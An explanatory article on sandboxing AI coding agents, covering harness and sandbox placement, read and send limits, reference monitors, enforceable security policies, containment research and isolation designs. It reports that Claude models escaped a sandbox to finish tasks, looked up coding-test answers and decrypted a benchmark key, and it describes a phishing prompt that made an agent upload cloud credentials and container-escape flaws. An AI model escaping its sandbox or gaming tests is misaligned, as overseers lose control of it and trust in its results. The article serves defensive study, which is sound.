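# Sandboxing AI agents: how it limits access to data, and whether it contains unintended behaviour

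## What a sandbox for an AI agent is and what it protects

An AI agent is a model (a trained AI system that produces text) running in a loop with tools that turn its text into actions on a computer, such as opening a file, starting a program or fetching a web page. A sandbox is a restricted environment for those actions. Code inside it can read and change only certain files and contact only certain places on the network. A written policy lists what the code may access, and the operating system or something beneath it enforces this policy, so the limits do not depend on how the model behaves. Sandboxes range widely in strength, from a few restrictions on an ordinary process to a complete simulated computer. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two agents that write and run software on a programmer's own machine, both include a sandbox.

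A developer might run such an agent on a work laptop to work on a billing program, whose code is in the project folder. The disk also holds, outside that folder, a cloud key (a small file that gives whoever has it control over the company's rented servers) and a spreadsheet of customer records that the developer exported while looking into a complaint. The sandbox is there mostly to protect the key and the records.

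### One request, step by step

The developer asks the agent to find out why a test in the billing program fails and to fix it. Most agents handle such a request in much the same way, and Bolin (2026) describes the process for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The request goes to the harness, the ordinary software that runs the loop. The harness puts the request into a longer text, which also lists the available tools, names the current folder and describes the sandbox's file permissions and network access, and sends it all to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text naming a tool and its arguments (run the test suite in this folder, for example). Nothing happens to the billing program until the harness parses this text and starts the command. The harness then adds the command's output to the accumulated text and sends all of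 it back to the model. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model replies with an ordinary message and control returns to the developer.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, reduce the agent loop to a few lines of pseudocode. At each step, the model receives the list of messages and its output is appended to that list. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result too. Whatever a tool returns therefore ends up in the same list as the developer's instructions. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found that all of them mix trusted and untrusted material in this way.

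A laptop sandbox usually covers only one of these steps, running the command. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, describes how the operating system launches each command with reduced permissions, which every process the command starts inherits. If the test suite starts Python and Python starts Git, both stay inside the sandbox. The harness runs outside it, with the developer's own permissions. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are normally on the provider's servers rather than the laptop. (Some people run a model locally, and Codex can connect to any server with the right interface.) So a laptop sandbox contains the model's actions, not the model itself. Code that broke out of the sandbox would gain access to the laptop, but that alone would not give it the weights.

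When a command prints a file, the harness sends the contents to the provider so the model can read them. The sandbox's network limit doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the command and not to the harness's own connection. If the model is remote, a developer who wants the customer records to stay on the laptop therefore has to limit what commands can read.

The sandbox also does not cover every tool, so "sandboxed agent" often means only that the agent's commands run in a sandbox. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, while tools from MCP servers (add-ons that connect an agent to other software through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol) have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code has a similar gap. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Sandboxing*, its sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes. The built-in tools for reading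 and editing files use a separate permission system, and an agent that controls the screen does so on the user's real desktop.

Anthropic has changed its mind more than once about where to put the harness. Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, at first ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the advantage was that no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant an exception. Claude Code does have such a process, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval can get it to run something outside the sandbox. Anthropic still moved Cowork's harness out of the virtual machine, because any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable. It judged that the move weakened security only minimally, since the virtual machine still confined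 the code.

Security was a reason for the move in Managed Agents, a hosted service. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put the harness, the access tokens and the model's code in one container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. A hostile instruction could expose the tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment. In both cases, the risk depends on which valuable assets are on the same side of the boundary as the model's code. A harness inside the boundary is tolerable if it holds nothing worth stealing. Anthropic also documents deployments in which the whole agent program runs inside the boundary and makes calls with a credential that it cannot access.

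| Product | Where the harness runs | Where the model's commands run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Codex and Claude Code on a laptop | On the laptop, outside the sandbox | On the laptop, inside the sandbox |
| claude.ai (chat with code execution) | Anthropic's servers | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers |
| Claude Cowork, first version | Inside a virtual machine on the user's computer | Inside the same virtual machine |
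| Claude Cowork, later version | On the user's computer, outside the virtual machine | Inside the virtual machine |
| Managed Agents, first version | In a container with the access tokens | In the same container |
| Managed Agents, later version | Outside the container | In a container that the tokens stay out of |

### Limits on reading and limits on sending

Code in the sandbox can leak a file only if it can read the file and send the contents somewhere, and a sandbox can block either step.

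Limiting what the agent can read is enough to protect the cloud key. The agent doesn't need the key to fix a failing test, so the policy can make the key's file unreadable. This prevents exfiltration (the unauthorised sending of data out of the place that holds it) of the key, even over an open network. Anthropic relies on the same principle, that credentials which never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, regardless of who or what is behind the attempt.

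The customer records are harder to protect. Suppose the billing program crashes only on certain real records. The agent then needs to read the spreadsheet, so a limit on reading would prevent the repair as well as the leak. The protection has to come entirely from limiting what the agent can send. If commands in the sandbox have no network access, they can read every record but can't pass any to an outside party other than the model's provider.

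Blocking only some network traffic gives weaker protection than blocking all of it. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com, where programmers store and share code, can let data leave. If the policy permits traffic to the cloud company, code in the sandbox can also use the cloud key to delete the servers, even if the key never leaves the sandbox.

The network and file limits also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) points out that without a network limit, a compromised agent could send away the user's SSH keys, which open other machines, and that without a file limit, it could escape the sandbox and gain network access. The risk of escape comes more from writing files than from reading them. For instance, if code can change the developer's shell settings, a process outside any sandbox may later execute those changes.

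By default, both Codex and Claude Code protect data mainly by limiting where the agent can send it. According to Wiesen, Codex can read files almost anywhere, can write only in the project folder and has no internet access unless the user grants it. Claude Code's sandbox allows the agent to read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, write in the working folder and connect to approved domains. On the example laptop, either agent can therefore probably read both the key and the records, and the network limit stops it from sending them elsewhere. Anthropic's assurance in 2025 that a compromised Claude Code can't steal SSH keys also seems to depend mostly on that limit, unless the keys are in a denied directory. Users can restrict what the agent reads, too. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the documentation for Codex, explains how to make chosen files such as local secrets unreadable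 while leaving the project folder writable, and the developer should do this with the cloud key.

### Confinement before agents

The distinction between reading and sending data is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a user who runs somebody else's program on private data. Designers already knew well enough how to stop the program from accessing data the user hadn't granted it, but it could still pass the granted data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He added that wrong answers leave the user with evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. The customer records pose this problem as soon as the agent needs them, but the cloud key doesn't as long as the policy keeps it unreadable.

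Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which a confined program can't call any other program. This would work, but he thought it impractical because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can carry information. His weaker rule lets a confined program call another program if that program is trusted or also confined. Information can also leak through covert channels, which are not meant for communication, such as a program's effect on the system's load. Lampson insisted that confinement is a constraint on how a program runs, not a property of the program. He wanted it to work for any program, so his note still applies to code that a model has just written.

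Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wrote that this limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. For the failing test, it would mean access to only the project folder and the test tools. Saltzer and Schroeder also described systems, such as IBM's VM/370, that isolated users so completely that each might as well have had a private computer. Cloud companies keep their customers apart in much the same way today.

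Sandboxing was next proposed for web software. In 1996 Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues, in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, proposed restricting the helper programs that browsers used to process data from the network. These programs were usually too complex to be free of bugs, and an adversary might have written the data. In 2008 Google's Chrome applied the idea to the browser itself. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes a split between a part that deals with the operating system and a rendering engine that runs with restricted privileges in a sandbox. The reason, according to Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008), was that perfect code is almost impossible in a project of that size. The rendering engine suits a sandbox well because it turns a web page into a picture, and its designers know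 in advance what it needs.

### What agents change

Nobody knows in advance what a coding agent will need. Wiesen faced this problem when OpenAI wanted a sandbox for Codex on Windows. Microsoft designed AppContainer for apps whose requirements are clear from the start, but Codex runs shells, Git, Python, package managers, build tools and whatever other programs the model calls. Windows Sandbox can run nearly anything, but it is a disposable virtual machine, and Codex has to work with the developer's actual files and tools. OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. Until then, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command or let it run without restrictions.

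Least privilege requires someone to list in advance the fewest permissions an agent needs. But the model writes new code at run time, and it may become clear that the agent needs the customer records only after the third attempted fix. Pirch and colleagues observe something similar about skills, which are written descriptions of how an agent should do a job. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. A policy written beforehand is therefore a guess, and a strict one makes the agent less useful. On claude.ai, the model's code runs in a temporary container with no access to the user's files. Anthropic calls the possible damage there minimal, but concedes that the most Claude can do there is minimal too. There is pressure to give agents more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to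 take down an internal service, and that this level of access is now routine.

### Three sources of unwanted action

Lampson was concerned about the owner of the borrowed program, and Chrome's engineers were concerned about hostile web pages. With an AI agent, harm can come from the user, the model or an outsider.

Users may cause harm deliberately, or carelessly by running a destructive command they don't understand or telling the agent to get round an annoying check. Asking users to approve each action is a poor remedy, since Anthropic found that they approved roughly 93% of requests.

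The model may also do something that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark and decrypted its answer key. The company writes that more capable models make fewer plain mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Better models therefore don't necessarily reduce this risk.

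Outsiders can attack the harness or the network equipment in conventional ways, or they can use prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them. On the example laptop, the attacker might hide them in the description file of a software library that the billing program uses. Once the agent opens the file, the message list contains the attacker's sentences alongside the developer's.

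These categories overlap in practice. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. It looked like routine set-up work, but one step had the model send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The model did so in 24 of 25 runs, a success rate that applies to one well-made prompt, not to such attacks in general. An attacker wrote the instruction, but the employee pasted it in good faith, so the model was obeying its user. A defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes would therefore not detect the attack. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, through a file limit that kept the credentials out of reach and a network limit that blocked the upload.

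The case for using one boundary against all three is that enforcing it doesn't require working out the motive behind a request. The operating system compares a file path or a network destination with the policy, so a request to open the cloud key is treated the same way whether a careless user, an overeager model or an injected sentence led to it.

The boundary doesn't protect equally well against each source of harm. The developer controls the laptop and can switch Codex to a mode with no sandbox, so a laptop sandbox guards against the user's carelessness but hardly against malice. On claude.ai, Anthropic is protecting its own infrastructure and its customers from one another, and a malicious customer can't simply turn the container off. Whatever the source of harm, the agent can still wreck the billing program, because the sandbox has to let it edit its files.

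## Why a sandbox is argued to hold whatever the model does

There is a short argument for using the same boundary against careless users, injected instructions, and models that do more than they were asked. Let A be the set of actions the policy allows, where an action is anything code does outside its own memory, such as reading a file or sending data.

1. Every action passes through an enforcer outside the model (on a laptop, the operating system).
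2. The enforcer lets an action take effect only if it is in A.
3. Therefore every action that takes effect, in every run, is in A.

The third line follows because a run that broke the policy would need a first action outside A that took effect. That action would have to pass through the enforcer, which lets nothing outside A take effect. The proof assumes nothing about the model, including that its training worked or that the text it reads is free of hostile instructions. The conclusion therefore covers a model that acts at random as well as one that is trying to break out.

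The standard example is a credential that never enters the sandbox. On the example laptop, suppose no permitted action returns the contents of the file that holds the cloud key. The key is a long random string, so code in the sandbox can't work it out from other data or send it anywhere, except by an extremely lucky guess. But the condition is hard to meet, because it covers every copy of the key. If someone once pasted the key into the billing program's settings, the agent can read that copy however well the policy protects the original.

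### The reference monitor

The classic description of such an enforcer comes from the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of an expert panel, which worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. A model that writes its own code is in much the same position as that user, and the panel's design did not rely on the programmer's goodwill.

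Anderson required the monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof, and "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

The argument depends first on the monitor always being invoked. Anderson wrote that if the checks stop for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. His example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. To read or write data, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. Agents have a similar gap wherever a tool runs outside the sandbox, as Claude Code's built-in file tools do. Checks can also begin too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code execute before the user had consented to anything.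 In the most direct case, Claude Code acted on a project folder's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by leaving such settings unread until the user agrees.

Both the enforcer's code and its policy have to be tamper-proof. If the agent can edit the file that lists the permitted domains, it can add a domain and the enforcer will allow access to it, even though the enforcer's code is intact.

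The monitor has to be small enough to analyse completely, because failed break-ins can't show that it works in every case. Anderson pointed out that when hired attackers fail, the only safe conclusion is that the system's security is unknown. The Honeywell operating system had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was far too many to analyse completely, according to the report. The operating systems that enforce agent sandboxes today are much larger, so most of these sandboxes don't meet this requirement. They rely on a track record instead. Anthropic trusts standard virtual machines and system-call filters because they have withstood more attacks than anything a company could build for itself, and it reports that these held while its own additions failed. This is good evidence, but it is weaker than the complete analysis Anderson wanted, and it covers only past attackers.

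Even a monitor that met all three requirements would enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one. So the argument depends on the policy being right, meaning that A contains only what the policy's author intended to allow. A developer who makes the folder of secrets unreadable but forgets the backup copy has got A wrong. The argument also depends on permitted actions being harmless. Without that premise, it shows only that every action was permitted, and an agent permitted to edit the billing program can still make it charge customers twice.

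### What an enforcer can guarantee

Even a perfect enforcer cannot enforce some policies. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out the limits of mechanisms that monitor a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break the policy. These include firewalls, reference monitors and most operating-system protections. Such a mechanism can use what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, but not what it will do later or what it would have done with different data.

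Write *p*(σ) for the statement that a run σ is acceptable. Schneider showed that a policy has to satisfy three conditions before a mechanism of this kind can enforce it:

- The policy judges each run by itself. A program complies exactly when *p*(σ) is true for every one of its runs.
- Nothing later can redeem a bad beginning. If *p*(τ) is false for a partial run τ, it is false for every continuation of τ.
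- Every bad run goes bad at some definite point. If *p*(σ) is false, *p* is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens. In Schneider's definition, the mechanism stops the program. A sandbox usually refuses the action and returns an error instead, but Schneider found that adding this option doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

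Access control meets the conditions. "Never open the key's file" is a safety property, because a run violates it the moment the program tries to open the file. What the policy allows can also depend on what has happened so far. One of Schneider's examples is a policy that forbids sending any message after reading a file. The enforcer starts in a state where the program may do anything, and the first file read moves it to a second state where sending is blocked. If the policy counted only reads of the customer records, an agent could download the libraries it needs and then read the records, with sending blocked for the rest of the run. Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that whoever writes the policy has to find them all.

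Control of information flow, meaning what an observer can infer about secret data, does not meet the conditions. Suppose the agent reads the customer records and then writes "test failed" in a public log. Whether this reveals anything about the records depends on whether different records would have led the agent to write something else. Noninterference, the formal version of the requirement, therefore compares different runs, and a mechanism that checks runs one at a time can't enforce exactly this policy. It can enforce a stricter policy, such as a ban on all sending, that prevents the leaks but also blocks many harmless messages. A sandbox with no network access takes this approach.

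The customer records are harder to protect than the cloud key because an enforcer can't let the agent use the records while blocking only the messages that would reveal something about them.

A sandbox also can't guarantee that something good will eventually happen, such as the agent fixing the test, because a run that hasn't yet produced the good result might still do so. It can't enforce every safety property either. A rule that no user may wait more than ten seconds for a file is a safety property, but the enforcer can't stop time from passing. Schneider's result assumes that the enforcer has enough control over the program to prevent the forbidden step. It also assumes that the program can't corrupt the enforcer or act without the enforcer detecting it, which are two of Anderson's requirements.

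Several enforcers used together enforce all of their policies, because an extra restriction never makes a program violate a safety property. A developer can therefore add a network limit to a file limit without checking whether it weakens the file limit, although each added restriction may block more legitimate work.

### Defences that work by likelihood

Most other defences for agents make a bad action less likely but don't rule it out. Anthropic published figures for several of these defences in May 2026.

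Users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so this is not an error rate. But Anthropic also found that users gave each prompt less attention as they saw more of them, so an approval is weak evidence that the user considered the request. Adding a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model checks commands before they run and decides whether to allow them. It blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands and catches about 83% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. If an agent attempted ten overeager actions during a long task, and the check had an independent 83% chance of catching each, at least one would get through about 84% of the time. That is a reason to run the check inside a sandbox, as Anthropic recommends, rather than in place of one.

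Anthropic cites a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on the model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, well above the measured 5–6%.

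The simplest explanation is rounding. A true single-attempt rate of 0.06% would round to 0.1%, and the formula would then give 5.8%. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose a tenth of the test scenarios are vulnerable, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are immune. The average success rate for one attempt is still 0.1%, but the average chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only 6.3%, because attacks on the immune scenarios never succeed. Adaptation should raise the rate, since an attacker who learns from failures should do better than one who repeats them. The published figures don't separate these effects. Under any of these explanations, a success rate that looks negligible for one attempt is no longer negligible over many attempts.

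These rates also depend on the kind of attack. The benchmark tests resistance to injected instructions, but in Anthropic's phishing exercise the prompt reached Claude as the user's own request, and it worked in 24 of 25 tries. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. Staff later discussed the prompt on the company's internal Slack, until someone noticed that some of the company's agents read Slack. They then added a marker to the thread that would show if an agent picked up the prompt.

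A file limit that covered the credentials would have blocked all 25 tries, because the operating system would have refused the same request each time. Anthropic calls such a boundary deterministic because the enforcer always responds to a given request in the same way. The boundary can still fail if the enforcer has a flaw or the policy omits a path, and nobody knows the probability of that as well as Anthropic knows the miss rate of auto mode. Repeating a refused request doesn't help an attacker, but trying many different requests may.

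### The literature on confining advanced AI

Researchers discussed how to confine AI systems long before coding agents existed, and most doubted that a sandbox would hold against a sufficiently intelligent system. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) checked the security records of common sandboxing and virtual-machine software. A critical vulnerability had been found in every major product they checked within the previous two years, and the rate of discovery suggested that many more remained. They thought developers could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to think that any of these products could withstand a smarter-than-human attacker, now or in the future.

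This objection concerns the requirement that the enforcer be tamper-proof, and it is fair to distrust most of the software in question.

A history of flaws doesn't refute the logic of the argument, nor does it show that one attacker could exploit every layer of a well-built system in a single run. Babcock and colleagues recommended building such layers from several dissimilar mechanisms, so that an attacker reaches the outer ones only after breaking the inner ones, with alarms that shut the AI down when it tries to break them. The benefit is hard to calculate. If a model had a 10% chance of breaking each of two layers and the chances were independent, it would break both 1% of the time, but a model skilled enough to break one is more likely to be able to break the other.

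They also distinguished levels of containment by how burdensome they are. Virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes count as light containment, which is convenient enough for developers to accept but unlikely to hold a superintelligence. Heavy containment might restrict the AI to answering a few yes/no questions. By this classification, the sandboxes around today's coding agents are light containment. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), by the same three researchers, had noted that competitive projects would probably find the measures proposed until then too burdensome, and had argued that lighter ones could still reduce the risk. Babcock and colleagues regarded containment at any level as a tool for testing and developing AI safely, not as a long-term solution.

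A model could also act outside the sandbox through people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), considered an AI that only answers questions. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), point out that even this AI might manipulate the people who read its answers, and they cite an informal experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether an AI could persuade someone to release it. The sandbox permits the model to show text to a person, but what the person then does never passes through the enforcer. A mundane example is a developer copying a coding agent's suggested command into a terminal outside the sandbox.

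### The argument from undecidability

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that total containment is mathematically impossible. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that its program will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that can determine whether running any given program on any given input will do harm.

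Their proof shows that this procedure would solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no method can answer this for every program and input. For any program T, one can build a larger program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The larger program does harm exactly when T finishes. A procedure that could always predict harm would therefore reveal whether any given T finishes, so no such procedure can exist. To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can simulate any other program.

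The proof is sound, but a sandbox doesn't need the procedure that the proof rules out. Suppose the larger program runs in a sandbox whose policy excludes the harmful action. If T never finishes, the program never attempts the action, and if T finishes, the program attempts it and the enforcer refuses. The enforcer only has to compare one request with the policy, so nobody has to know beforehand whether the request will come. Schneider's enforcers work in the same way, without any information about the program's future. In exchange, a sandbox gives up the second half of the definition, which requires the control strategy to allow everything harmless. It will refuse some harmless actions, and in the extreme case it can refuse all of them.

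*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, argues instead that the impossibility result concerns a single procedure for all programs, whereas engineers routinely prove things about particular programs, including an operating system. It adds that developers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary programs. That suggestion doesn't fit coding agents, which are useful largely because they write and run whatever code the task needs. The point about particular programs fits the enforcer much better, since it is one fixed program that people can analyse in advance if it is small enough.

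Undecidability does matter for the premise that permitted actions do no harm. If the agent is allowed to write any code into the billing program, and the company later runs that code outside the sandbox, no general procedure can correctly determine whether every possible edit is harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods can work in practice, with an error rate that may be very small but is never zero.

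### Intentions and abilities

The guarantee does not depend on what the model intends, but whether its premises hold can depend on how capable the model is. If the enforcer has a flaw that nobody has found, a hostile model that can't find it stays within A on every run, but a more capable model with no hostile aim may find it while trying to make a test pass. Anthropic has reported that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task.

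Some premises depend more on the model's ability than others. A policy that blocks ten known ways of sending data fails once a model finds an eleventh. Keeping the cloud key out of the sandbox is more robust, because even a highly skilled model can't write code that calculates a random string from data that don't contain it. To get the key, the model would have to break the sandbox's boundary or find a copy that someone left inside.

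## Separating the agent's code from the host computer

An enforcer protects the cloud key and the customer records only if the agent's code can't bypass or corrupt it. On the example laptop, the enforcer is the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the agent's commands run on that same kernel. Stronger designs put a second kernel or a whole simulated computer between the commands and the host, the computer that the sandbox runs on and should protect. The designs differ mainly in their trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the boundary to hold.

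### How a program reads a file

An ordinary program can calculate and use its own memory, but to use the disk or the network it must make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to act on its behalf. Suppose the billing program's test suite reads the spreadsheet of customer records. It gives the processor the number that stands for "open" and the memory address of the file's name, then executes a special instruction that switches the processor into a privileged mode and starts the kernel's code. The kernel looks up the name, checks that this user may read the file, and returns a number that stands for the open file. The test suite makes a second call, "read", with that number, and the kernel copies the file's contents into the test suite's memory.

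Linux does its main permission check when a program opens a file. If that program passes the open file to another program, the second program can usually read it without a further check on the path.

Almost everything a sandbox needs to control goes through a system call, so the kernel is a natural place for the checks. But this means trusting a lot of code, because Linux has more than 300 system calls and the code behind them runs in privileged mode. If sandboxed code can exploit a serious flaw in any call it is allowed to make, it may take control of the kernel, including the rules that confine it.

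### Restrictions on an ordinary process

The lightest sandboxes run the program on the host's kernel but restrict what it can ask the kernel to do. On Linux, seccomp (short for secure computing) limits which of these requests, known as system calls, a process can make. Andrea Arcangeli devised it in 2005 so that people could let strangers run calculations on their computers. In its original form, a process could do little except exit and read or write files that were already open. Developers can now write their own filters to choose which calls to allow. A filter has access to the memory address of a file's name but not to the name itself, so it can't distinguish customer records from any other file.

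Landlock limits a process and its children to a list of permitted file paths. Bubblewrap gives a process its own view of the file system, which leaves out forbidden folders. On a Mac, Seatbelt checks each operation against a written profile. Sandboxes often combine such tools. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents, uses seccomp to catch every network call the agent makes and Landlock to limit which paths it can use.

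If the policy allows the test suite to read the records, the read then goes through the same kernel and disk as it would without a sandbox. The trusted computing base therefore includes the host's entire kernel, and a serious flaw in it can expose the whole laptop. The restrictions add little overhead, because the kernel only makes some extra comparisons and no second system has to start. Anthropic lists the overhead of Claude Code's sandbox, which uses Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux, as low latency.

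This kind of sandbox also depends on what the operating system offers. On Windows, Wiesen explains, OpenAI had to build the Codex sandbox out of user accounts. The current version creates two extra accounts on the computer and runs the model's commands under one of them. A command can change a file only if both the account and an identity created solely for the sandbox have permission to write there. An earlier prototype ran commands under the developer's own account, so Windows could not apply a firewall rule to those commands alone. Using separate accounts fixes this, but setting them up requires administrator rights, which the prototype did not need.

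### Containers

A container also runs on the host's kernel. Linux containers use the same kernel features as bubblewrap, and usually add their own system files and limits on memory and processor time. When the test suite opens the records, the kernel looks for them in the container's file tree, where they exist only if someone attached the folder. If they are there, the kernel reads them as before.

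A container has a larger trusted computing base than a restricted process. It includes the host's kernel and the software that creates and manages containers, and that software has had flaws. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, gives the example of runc, a program that starts containers for many agent sandboxes. A flaw in runc left a reference to a host folder open, which a specially made container could use to reach the host's files. The developers of runc have patched this flaw.

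*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that lists more than 200 weaknesses across the layers of container software. It also cites guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers that ordinary containers alone are generally not a strong boundary. The centre recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove privileges the program doesn't need.

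Containers are popular because they are fast and can run nearly any Linux software. In a test by Abdollahi and colleagues, moving two communicating processes into separate containers changed the speed of data transfer between them by at most 13%.

### A substitute kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, keeps the agent's code from calling the host's kernel directly. It catches each system call and answers it with its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program on the host. When the test suite opens the records, gVisor looks up the name in its own version of the file system. If it needs the contents, it gets them from the host through a much smaller set of calls than Linux offers.

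gVisor still runs on the host's kernel, but an attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in that kernel that gVisor's few system calls can trigger. The trusted computing base now includes gVisor itself, and Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research that documented vulnerabilities in its network code.

The extra layer can be slow. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) reported that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long under gVisor and that opening a file took 216 times as long. Google has since reworked how gVisor handles files, so the file-opening figure is probably out of date. The slowdown may not matter for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model, but it might for a test suite that opens thousands of small files.

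### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel, called the guest kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to keep each one within its own share of memory. A microVM, such as those run by Amazon's Firecracker, is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly and simulates very few devices.

The test suite's call now goes to the guest kernel, which finds the records in the guest's file system. But the guest has no real disk. In the common arrangement that Abdollahi and colleagues describe, the guest kernel puts a request in memory it shares with a program on the host, along with the address and length of a buffer for the answer. It then signals the host program, which fetches the data, fills the buffer and signals back. The host program only has to handle a few kinds of request, so it exposes far less to an attacker than a full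 set of system calls would.

A virtual machine's boundary depends on the hypervisor, the programs that simulate devices, and the parts of the host's kernel that support them. An agent that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel can control the guest and anything attached to it. To escape the guest, the agent needs a flaw in the hypervisor or a device program, or a mistake in what someone attached.

In exchange, a virtual machine has to start a second kernel, which takes time and memory. Firecracker's designers reported in 2020 that a microVM begins running application code within about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. Full desktop virtual machines take longer to start. According to Marchand and colleagues, large providers that run models for customers typically use microVMs or gVisor, while many open-source agents and tools for developers' own machines use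 standard Docker containers.

Some processors can also protect a virtual machine from its host. AMD, Intel and Arm each offer this feature, usually called confidential computing. The hardware and its firmware stop the host's operating system from reading or altering the guest's private memory. A file read works much as in any other virtual machine, except that the guest has to place its request in memory it shares with the host, which can see the data there unless the guest encrypts it. Cloud customers use confidential computing when they don't want to trust the cloud company. It adds little protection for the host against an agent, but it can protect the software that supervises the agent.

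| Type | What the agent's code shares with the host | What has to work correctly | What a kernel flaw can expose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process restrictions | The kernel and, unless the policy hides them, the files | The host's kernel | The whole host |
| Container | The kernel and attached folders | The host's kernel and the container software | The whole host |
| gVisor | The host's kernel, indirectly, and attached folders | gVisor and the part of the host's kernel it uses | The host, if the flaw is reachable through gVisor |
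| MicroVM | Hardware, simulated devices and attached folders | The hypervisor, device programs and supporting host kernel | For a guest flaw, the guest and whatever is attached to it |
| Hardware-protected virtual machine | The same, except for the guest's private memory | The same to protect the host; the processor and firmware to protect the guest | For a guest flaw, the same; for a host flaw, the host but not the guest's private memory |

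The speed figures above come from different machines and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Rashidi, who surveyed 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments, found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark.

### Designs in current use

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation for each of its three main agent products. The temporary containers on claude.ai run under gVisor. Claude Code uses process restrictions because it has to work with a developer's real files and tools. Claude Cowork uses a virtual machine, partly because its users are office workers who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe.

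Anthropic moved Cowork's harness out of the virtual machine and has since changed the design again. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, by October 2026 sessions ran on Anthropic's servers by default, with the harness and the model's code together in one temporary sandbox. Existing desktop users can still run sessions locally, with only the model's code in a virtual machine.

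According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses Seatbelt on a Mac, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, and the account-based sandbox on Windows. Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in containers that OpenAI manages. During set-up, these containers can use the network and hold secrets such as passwords for installing software. OpenAI removes the secrets before the agent starts work, so even an agent that broke every restriction inside its container would not find them there. The agent works offline by default.

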